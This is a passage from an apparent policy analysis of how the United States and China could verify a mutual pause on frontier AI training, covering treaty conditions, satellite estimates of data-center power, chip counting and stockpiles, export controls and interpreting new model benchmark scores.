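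Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research first and left the actual measures for later. Finke would impose the restrictions at once and defer only the conditions for lifting them. The delay would let the parties see how safety research fares under a cap, but it would also postpone the hardest part of the negotiation until the agreement was about to expire.

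Scher and colleagues expect to need much longer, potentially decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be enough. Their treaty has unlimited duration, and none of its articles states when the limits should end. The accompanying report offers a list of possible conditions, whose details the authors leave open:

- researchers in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) have solved problems successfully for years;
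- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored AI project exists and proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might also require progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and international instability.

In Miotti's treaty, an international agency may lift the ban once it has "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy superintelligence safely. That agency doesn't exist, and the parties promise only to negotiate about creating it. In the meantime they would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The conditional treaty sets no separate test for restarting a halted model, so presumably the institutes would have to be convinced that the model's risks were acceptable.

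### Could two rivals agree that a condition is met?

Suppose that after five years Washington believes the risks have fallen far enough to resume development and Beijing does not. Under Finke's terms, the pause would end because both governments must agree to extend it. Under the terms of Scher and colleagues, the cap would stay because both must agree to raise it. The default when the two governments disagree may therefore matter more than the list of conditions.

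If the pause ends automatically, a government that wants to race can reject every proposed condition until the term runs out. If it continues automatically, a government can hold its rival back indefinitely by never agreeing to let development resume, and the frustrated rival may cheat or withdraw. Finke similarly argues that an agreement invites violations if it leaves states too little freedom to change their minds. A state with a lead of about seven months would probably accept an automatic end more readily than the state behind it would.

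The parties could confirm whether a joint AI project existed, since they would have founded it, but they could not confirm "due caution" in the same way. The project would still need its own rules for how far it should go. Finke warns that if the terms required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the whole agreement in force by staying out.

The result of a test of misuse controls depends heavily on how the testers run it. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded on individual cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the system to a public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the agreement had required that no tester defeat the system in all ten cases, Washington could have cited the first trial as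 a pass and Beijing the second as a failure. The parties would need to agree on the number of testers, their time and their access before anyone knew the result.

Tests for loss of control are less mature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI safety institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A government that wanted to resume development could use that ambiguity to dismiss an alarming result, while one that wanted to wait could reply that testers cannot anticipate every danger.

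Scher and colleagues ask for an alignment record, but they expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, which their cap would prevent anyone from training. Researchers could succeed for years on permitted models without showing that the same methods work on stronger ones, so a cautious government would always have a reasonable argument for waiting.

An expert vote could work in place of expert consensus. If, hypothetically, Washington and Beijing each appointed ten members of a council and required 15 votes to raise the cap, at least five members from each side would have to agree. Both governments could verify the count, but they could also appoint loyalists or pressure their own experts, so the vote might reflect the governments' preferences more than the risk. Finke adds that governments and experts may weigh risks differently, for instance if one cares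 more about unemployment and the other about rogue AI.

The question put to the council would also need careful drafting. In one of Finke's examples, experts estimate the chance of human extinction with and without the agreement. As worded, the agreement would end if that chance were substantially lower with it, which is when the agreement would be most useful. Finke presumably meant that it would end if the chance were substantially lower without it.

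Raising the cap in small steps, as Finke suggests, would make each of these disagreements matter less. Two governments that could not agree that superintelligence was safe might still agree to raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and test the resulting models. Such a step is hard to reverse, though, because the new models would still exist after the parties lowered the cap again.

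## Do new data centers and electricity use show that a rival has broken a pause?

One side cannot count the operations in the other's training run from outside, but it can photograph the building that contains the chips and estimate how much electricity the building could use. How much this helps depends mainly on how low the cap is.

### What an outsider can observe

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which lowers the voltage of power from the grid. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables leaving it are still visible.

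Construction is the easiest stage to follow. Free satellite images, taken about every three days when clouds allow, are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, which are taken only sporadically. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used such images to check a developer's statements about a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August.

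A finished site changes much less, and the Federation considers satellite images better suited to tracking construction than ongoing activity. Analysts must then rely on small signs. At Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, they looked for colored blurs from spinning fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked in front of a building, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Infrared images, which Baker and colleagues suggest for finding hidden sites, can also show heat.

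### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate IT power, the electricity that a site's computing hardware can draw:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Cooling and other losses bring the site's total power to about 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power. Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

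Permits are a second source. American companies need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often state how many generators a company plans and how powerful they are. Many of these applications are online, so Chinese analysts can read them. American analysts have fewer such documents for China, although a local government announced an acceptance filing for one Horinger building in September 2026. Public records would therefore make the American side of a pause easier to check than the Chinese side.

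Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. Epoch can also misidentify the type of cooling. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious external fans but can contain tens of thousands of AI chips.

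Incomplete coverage is the larger weakness. In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Chinese sites make up very little of the database. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch's data, counts three among 86 and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more. But Epoch finds many of its sites through news reports and company announcements, which a government hiding a data center would try to prevent.

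### The largest sites and how quickly they went up

Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The last column of this table shows each site's IT power divided by its computing capacity.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 kW |
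| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 kW |

By these estimates, a megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. A pause that gave both countries the same power limit would therefore allow the United States more computing. A limit in H100-equivalents would treat both countries alike, but to check it, an outsider would have to guess which chips are in a data center.

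Colossus 1, also in Memphis, was built fastest. Construction began on 24 April 2024, and 100,000 H100s were running by 2 September, 131 days later, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. xAI claims in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it took 122 days. The company saved time by converting an existing building.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that Finke's figure of 12 months for a gigawatt site is slightly too short even for the fastest builders. Land clearing began at the end of February 2025. IT power reached 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June, so the site's total power passed one gigawatt after 13 to 16 months. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have each taken about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation.

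An observer who missed the early stages of construction would still have some warning. Epoch assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is complete, unless its cooling or power equipment is late.

### How much power does a forbidden run need?

At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Assume also that it needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and network. The power figure agrees with Epoch's 139 MW for the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1. The length of a run is then

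days = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

| Size of run | H100s | Duration | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 145 days | 140 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 4 years | 14 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | 9½ months | 0.14 MW |

Scher and colleagues' 12 days for the 1,000-chip run would require each chip to do more than twice as much useful work.

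If a pause banned training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a rival trying to finish a banned run quickly would need a site of about 140 MW, and few buildings use that much power. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. An intelligence agency could check a list of that length and watch the largest sites closely.

With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, the cheater needs only about 1.4 MW. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can't be distinguished from outside by its power signature. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers are roughly that size or larger, and large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses use similar amounts of power around the clock. Electricity records could narrow the search, but only if the utility cooperates and the site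 doesn't generate its own power.

Remote observation may therefore be enough to enforce a high limit, but it can't enforce a low one. The MIRI draft's registration threshold is 16 H100s, which draw only about 22 kW, so enforcing it would take chip records, inspectors and informants.

Even a high limit leaves two gaps. The first is that a rival could do forbidden work at known sites. Epoch AI reports that data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. At New Carlisle, the unused part would be roughly 200 to 400 MW, more than the 140 MW the large run needs. An operator could also move chips from permitted work to forbidden work without using more power.

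The second gap is that a developer could split a training run between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explores a single 10 GW run spread over 23 sites near existing gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. If such runs are practical, a limit of 100 MW per site would not stop a 140 MW run, since two sites of 70 MW could share it. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would put more weight on tracking chips than on finding data centers.

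### The same building can serve many purposes

Outsiders can see little of how a data center is used. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, and Epoch assumes the takeover began in June. Epoch learned of the new user from an announcement. A satellite image from 15 June showed no major change at the site since February, apart from new solar panels nearby. Three companies share Colossus 2, and nothing on its roof shows which of them is training a model.

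Ordinary cloud work, such as storing company records, is sometimes easier to rule out, because AI chips produce more heat in the same space and so need heavier cooling. Builders at Horinger cleared land for three zones at the same time in October 2023, but only two later received the heavy cooling typical of AI work. However, AI inference needs the same cooling as training, so nobody can tell from the cooling equipment whether a site is used for inference, which a pause would probably permit, or for training, which it would forbid.

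A new data center is also weak evidence because honest countries build them too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of rivals cheat, and that 95% of cheaters and 90% of honest rivals start a large data center in a given year. The chance that a rival who starts one is cheating is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.053,

so the discovery raises the suspicion from 5% to 5.3%. It would mean much more if the rival had promised not to build, or had failed to declare the site.

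### Which event should count?

Ground-breaking gives the longest warning. At Horinger, the first building started operating 20 months after land clearing began. But at the land-clearing stage all three zones looked alike, including the one that never received heavy cooling. Companies also abandon or delay projects. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, and OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes. A company that converts an old factory, as xAI did, may hardly break ground. A pause agreement could sensibly require a government to declare and explain a site when ground-breaking starts, but ground-breaking is a poor reason to end a pause.

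Energizing a site, or supplying it with enough power to run its chips, is closer to the start of a forbidden training run. It still leaves time to respond if the run is large, since 100,000 H100s would need another 145 days to complete it. But the date is hard to fix, because some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the computers are online. The date of grid connection may be too late, because a site may run on its own power first. Stargate Abilene was designed to begin with on-site gas generation and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The agreement would need to name a measurable event, such as the first day a site draws more than 10 MW, and provide a meter that both sides trust.

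A declared capacity would set a limit for each site, but estimates from satellite images are too rough to enforce it closely. If all 99 sites in Epoch's database were exactly at their declared limits, and its estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, about ten sites would appear to be more than 40% over. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 at 946 MW in early November, and a later update put it at 1,246 MW. These figures differ by less than a factor of 1.4, so an outsider who had only them could not tell whether SpaceXAI had expanded the site or Epoch had corrected its estimate.

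It would work better to count equipment. The two governments could declare the number of turbines, generators and cooling units at each site. The Federation of American Scientists reports that local permits allowed xAI 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but photographs from a plane showed 35 in April 2025. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. A rival could not fly a plane over the site without permission, but the Federation thinks satellite images would also have been enough. The declarations would still have to allow for repairs and replacements. When workers at Colossus 1 took out some chillers in September 2025 and installed cooling towers, Epoch's estimate of the site's IT power fell from 340 to 268 MW, then returned to 340 in November. A government that wanted credit for joining a pause could present a drop like that as a real cut.

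A refused inspection is still a clearer trigger than any of these, if the agreement gives the other side the right to inspect the site. Baker and colleagues think satellite images and news reports are especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They also mention checking that builders have not included hidden rooms for undeclared chips. An inspector inside the building could examine the chips and ask what they are doing, which satellite images cannot show.

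*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would reveal much of what happens inside known data centers, but the auditors couldn't visit sites they don't know about. Satellites could supply a manageable list of suspect sites if the compute limit were high, but at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP the list would include thousands of ordinary buildings, and a host country might reasonably refuse to open them all.

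### Should a pause ban construction outright?

A ban on large new AI data centers would spare both sides having to prove what a building was for. It would also preserve breakout time, because a party that left the pause would have only its existing sites and need months or years to build more.

Without a ban, breakout could become much faster during the pause. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued for two years, the largest site would grow about elevenfold, and a run that took 145 days at the start would take about 13 at the end. Growth would probably slow if nobody could train larger models. Even without a pause, the largest site that Epoch expects by 2028 has less than twice the power of Colossus 2. Even a doubling of capacity, though, would halve the time needed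 for a forbidden run.

China would have good reason to object to a ban, which would freeze the present gap in computing power. At the speed assumed above, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 98 days, while Horinger would need almost five years. China could combine several sites, but so could the United States. Beijing might accept a freeze only if American companies also shut down part of their largest sites, or if China could first build up to an agreed level. Allowing that construction would again make it unclear whether a photograph of a building site showed a violation.

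The ban would also limit services that the pause permits. A commentator argues on the blog Continuations that the loss would be small, because businesses will need years to make full use of what current models can do. But within a few weeks in 2026, Anthropic contracted for all of Colossus 1 and started using part of Colossus 2, which suggests that at least one large developer was short of computing capacity. It may have wanted the chips for training, however, and a pause would reduce that demand.

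A narrower ban could apply only to buildings with heavy cooling. Companies could then keep building data centers for ordinary cloud work, though new capacity for AI inference would still be illegal. Inspectors would have to return to the exempt buildings, since owners can add cooling later. At Colossus 2, the owner installed new arrays of fans after the first chips were running.

Neither ban would cover improvements inside existing buildings. If SpaceXAI replaced the original H100s at Colossus 1 with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it could run about 165,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000 on the same 139 MW, without building anything.

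## Should buying or stockpiling chips count as a breach?

A company can gain computing power by replacing the chips in an existing building, so a government that watches only buildings will miss some of its rival's gains. Counting the chips would, in principle, reveal them.

### Why chips are easy to count

Few companies can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. Most are made with a process that probably only two or three plants support. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore record most new chips before customers received them.

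The chips also cost a lot, about $31,000 for an H100 in 2025, so anyone who buys thousands leaves a trail of orders and payments. Scher and Thiergart propose locating each chip once, through declarations and inspections or at the factory. Cameras in the data center, or later a device in the chip that proves where it is, would then confirm that it stayed there.

### Where the count goes wrong

Inspectors at chip factories would miss the chips that already exist. The MIRI draft includes registers of those chips, with serial numbers where governments have them, which inspectors could compare with several years of sales records. Scher and colleagues still expect Beijing and Washington each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

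Smuggled chips are the least certain part of China's stock. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A million H100s could finish the 145-day run described earlier in about two weeks. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a server with eight H200s, the H100's successor, cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on China's unofficial market by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. That suggests buyers want more chips than they can get, but it doesn't show how many are smuggled in.

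Even legal sales are hard to track. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not disclose how much of the $2.4 billion came from H200s.

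Two unnamed people told Reuters that a much larger stock, about 600,000 H200s, was in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, CNA reports. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so this stock has more than seven times the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. At $31,000 a chip, it would have cost nearly $19 billion, about eight times the licensed sales for the quarter. Either most of the chips left Nvidia in other quarters, or Nvidia has not yet booked them as sales, or the 600,000 figure is wrong. It is also unclear whether a register should list them as China's, since Hong Kong is Chinese territory but the chips have not cleared mainland customs.

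Smaller numbers have got through. One of the sources said several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and three said intermediaries had shipped more by indirect routes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and allowed under American rules, at a total list price above $35 billion. If each card did a fifth of the work of an H100 (an invented ratio), the order would add another 600,000 H100-equivalents. A rule that named particular AI chips would not cover this order, which is one reason to count computing capacity instead.

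Estimates of China's own production are hard to compare because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder. For 2026, Bloomberg reported targets of 600,000 units of one model, the 910C, and up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips) across the whole range, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). Epoch AI instead estimates that the computing capacity Huawei produces in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

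Counting what Chinese factories make is an unreliable way to estimate Huawei's chip output. Huawei had got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and these supplied its production in 2024 and 2025, so a factory count for those years would have been too low. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out within nine months, but thought that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would have ample capacity to take over. Counting SMIC's wafers now could overestimate output, because Huawei lacks the memory to finish the chips. Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, so Huawei also uses foreign memory that it has stockpiled or smuggled in. A pause that counted only finished chips would let a party store dies and memory separately and assemble them later. The MIRI draft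 would monitor the production of both dies and memory.

### Four reasons to buy a chip

A state may buy chips to replace worn-out ones, to serve more users of permitted models, to store, or to use in a forbidden training run, and the invoice could be the same in all four cases.

Replacing chips leaves the total unchanged only if the old chips are out of use. Suppose a party with a million chips may replace a quarter of them each year, but the chips last six years. About 167,000 would wear out each year while the party bought 250,000, so after three years it would have about 250,000 extra working chips. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction.

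Growth in inference raises the total number of chips, but how they are connected can show what they are for. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, fast links among 128 chips and only a slow link to anything outside the group. The group could still produce text for customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. American analysts would therefore have had reason to treat any H200 order as a sign of training, even if the buyer wanted the chips for inference.

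Chips in storage draw no power and perform no operations, so meters and satellites would not detect them. Only records or a warehouse visit would reveal them.

Chips meant for a forbidden run look like stored chips until someone moves and connects them. Under the MIRI draft, a government must announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for the technical body's approval, except in emergencies. An unannounced transfer would be a much better trigger than a purchase, because it would be a breach whatever the chips were for and would happen on a particular day.

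### How a stockpile shortens breakout time

If a state decides to break the pause with a large training run, the time it needs is roughly

breakout time = time to obtain chips + time to install them + time to train.

A state with 100,000 H100s in operation would need 145 days to train a model that requires 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it also had 500,000 H100s in storage and could install them in 30 days (an invented figure), it could then train the model on all 600,000 in 24 days. The stockpile would cut the total from 145 days to 54, even if the state did no forbidden training before it decided to break the pause.

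A state without a stockpile would first have to wait for new chips. Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips. A stockpile would spare China a wait longer than Epoch's estimate of the American lead.

But stored chips are of little use without electricity. At 1.4 kW each, 600,000 H100s would need 840 MW, about five times the IT power at Horinger. Inspectors who found a large store would learn more by asking whether the owner also had empty halls with power and cooling.

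Limits on chip purchases do little to enforce a low cap. A developer with 10,000 H200s, the number that several Chinese companies have reportedly received, could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. The limits do more to slow a rival that tries to train a model far beyond the cap.

Both governments would have innocent reasons to stockpile chips. Nvidia ended its shipments without giving a reason, and a Chinese company that fears the next restriction will buy early. Huawei's store of TSMC dies kept its production going for about two years. American companies could say they were guarding against an interruption in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of their chips. But Beijing would see a rival that already has far more compute buying still more. Neither government could know whether the other's purchases were insurance.

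A stockpile is poor evidence of intent because honest and dishonest states would both want one. The better argument for limiting stockpiles is that they reduce the time the other side has to respond, whatever their owner intends.

### What a 16-chip limit does

The MIRI draft does not forbid anyone to buy chips, only to keep groups larger than 16 H100s outside declared facilities. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the largest undeclared group would need

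10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the draft's cap on new training. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume that developers use shorter numbers, which chips process faster, and keep the chips busier.

The limit gives less protection against further training of existing models, which is capped at 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that cap in six months at the slower speed and in about ten weeks at the faster one.

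A cheater could also split the work across many sites. One hundred groups of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and, if they worked together with no loss of efficiency, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. The draft counts chips that work together as a single group, so this would be a breach, but an inspector at any one site would find a legal number of chips. To catch it, a government would have to notice that someone was collecting the chips, and the draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

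### Three possible rules

Negotiators could ban chip purchases, cap each side's total, or let both sides buy freely and monitor how they use the chips. The table shows how each rule would treat the four acts.

| Act | Purchase ban | Declared ceiling | Free purchase, monitored use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn-out chips | Breach | Legal once inspectors certify that the old chips are destroyed | Legal |
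| Expanding permitted inference | Breach if it needs new chips | Legal up to the ceiling | Legal at a declared site |
| Storing chips unused | Breach if bought after the start date | Legal up to the ceiling | Legal if declared |
| Installing chips for a forbidden run | Breach of the training cap | Breach of the training cap | Breach of the training cap |

A ban on buying chips is the simplest rule and probably the worst. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the services that a pause permits would shrink as chips failed. Both sides would buy as many chips as they could before the ban started. Like a construction ban, a purchase ban would freeze the American advantage in compute, and it would do nothing about chips that a cheater already had.

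A ceiling on each side's total chips would let both replace old chips without shortening breakout time. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which the Executive Council may limit annual chip production to allow replacement and modest growth while preventing stockpiling. But the starting count would be hard to verify. Suppose that China's ceiling is 2 million H100-equivalents and it declares 1.5 million, including 100,000 smuggled chips. If smugglers had actually brought in a million, China would have 2.4 million but would still appear to comply. The two sides would also have to agree on the ceilings, which would be difficult because China would be unlikely to accept the present ratio and the United States would be unlikely to accept equality.

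The MIRI draft relies mainly on monitoring how chips are used. Owners may keep their chips and buy more, but if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owners must switch them off. Scher and colleagues also considered having states dismantle existing chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of useful services, since they think monitoring is feasible. But if purchases are unrestricted, breakout time shrinks as the stock of chips grows, and each side depends more heavily on the monitors.

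For a reciprocal pause, a ceiling on chip holdings combined with monitored use seems the best of these options, because each side is protected by having time to respond. Declared purchases below the ceiling would be legal. A count slightly above it would lead to an inquiry, not an automatic finding of breach, because the starting figures are so uncertain. Hiding chips or moving them without notice would be a breach.

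### Are export controls part of the bargain?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it began to consider applications to export H200s case by case. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at 50% of the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express. Besides limiting remote access, the American rules of 16 November targeted smuggling and restricted shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies had been using data centers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures.

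If a pause agreement did not mention these controls, Washington could treat Chinese chip purchases as defection, since they would help China catch up while American labs were paused. Beijing could treat the controls as bad faith, since the United States would be asking for joint restraint while keeping China from buying chips that American companies could buy.

Chip flows are also easy to misread as restraint. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused H200 deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA. CNA attributes the refusal to Beijing's reluctance to depend on American technology. If that is right, an American official who took it as a sign of reciprocation would have been mistaken. Beijing had also made no promise to refuse the chips, so it could have approved the imports at any time without breaking one.

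Export controls make chips easier to count in some ways and harder in others. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate with inspections. But a smuggled H200 lacks the known buyer and test record that come with a licensed one. The controls probably reduce the number of chips China has while making US estimates of that number less accurate.

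The MIRI draft would relax only some of the controls. Parties could normally sell each other chips, but a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a factory keeps producing chips for many years. This might be the opposite of what Beijing wants, since in 2026 it was turning away American chips to build its own industry.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. If throttling means tighter chip controls, the threat can work only if Washington is willing to withhold or ease them once China agrees.

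The agreement could at least list the controls in force on the day the pause starts, state that keeping them is not bad faith, and require talks before either side adds another. Licensed purchases below the ceiling would not count as defection. Under these terms, Washington would have had to consult Beijing before issuing the November rules, and it could not have treated China's purchases of H200s under US licenses as defection.

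## Does a new model or a capability demonstration prove forbidden training?

A ceiling on chips only limits what a rival could train. A new model is the most visible evidence of what the rival has actually trained.

Suppose both countries stop large training runs on 1 January, and on 1 July a Chinese lab releases a model far better than its last one. The lab may have trained it in secret during the pause. But it may also have finished training it in December, fine-tuned an older model within the rules, given an older model better tools or more inference compute, or trained a model on the outputs of an American one. More than one of these can be true.

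| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it | Could the other government get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | A large block of chip time that the lab can't account for | Only through inspectors or informants |
| Training finished before the pause | A dated record of the finished model | Only if the lab filed or published one |
| Permitted fine-tuning | Parameters close to those of an older model, and the log of a small run | The parameters, if the weights are open; the log, only from the lab |
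| Better tools | The gain disappears when testers use the same tools as before | Yes, if it can run the model |
| More inference | The gain disappears when testers fix the computing budget | Yes, if it can run the model |
| Distillation | Heavy use of another lab's model, in that lab's records | Yes, if the other lab is one of its own companies |

### Tools and inference

A model's score on a test depends partly on the harness, the software that decides what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. On the day OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. In the first, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, Astra could carry forward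 only the notes it wrote. The second used OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

Extra inference doesn't explain the difference, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost $26,000. But the amount of reasoning greatly affected scores within the standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting, 62.7% at the maximum and, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning switched off. One model therefore produced scores from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same test.

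Older models can improve in the same way. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after engineers changed two settings, with no new training. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Anthropic's Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%, but Strands Agents is a vendor advertising its own harness.

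Such scores are easy to misread. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still about eight times Sol's score, so better tools explain only part of the apparent improvement.

OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use, while ARC Prize told The Decoder that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair. During a pause, a government assessing danger should look at the higher score, because it is closer to what the system can do. To look for forbidden training, it should run the old and new models in the same harness with the same budget.

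Washington could usually do this with a Chinese model, since Chinese labs often publish their models' weights. Beijing would find it harder with an American model, because some American developers, such as Anthropic, restrict access by region. No outsider can test a model that its developer only demonstrates.

### When did the model exist?

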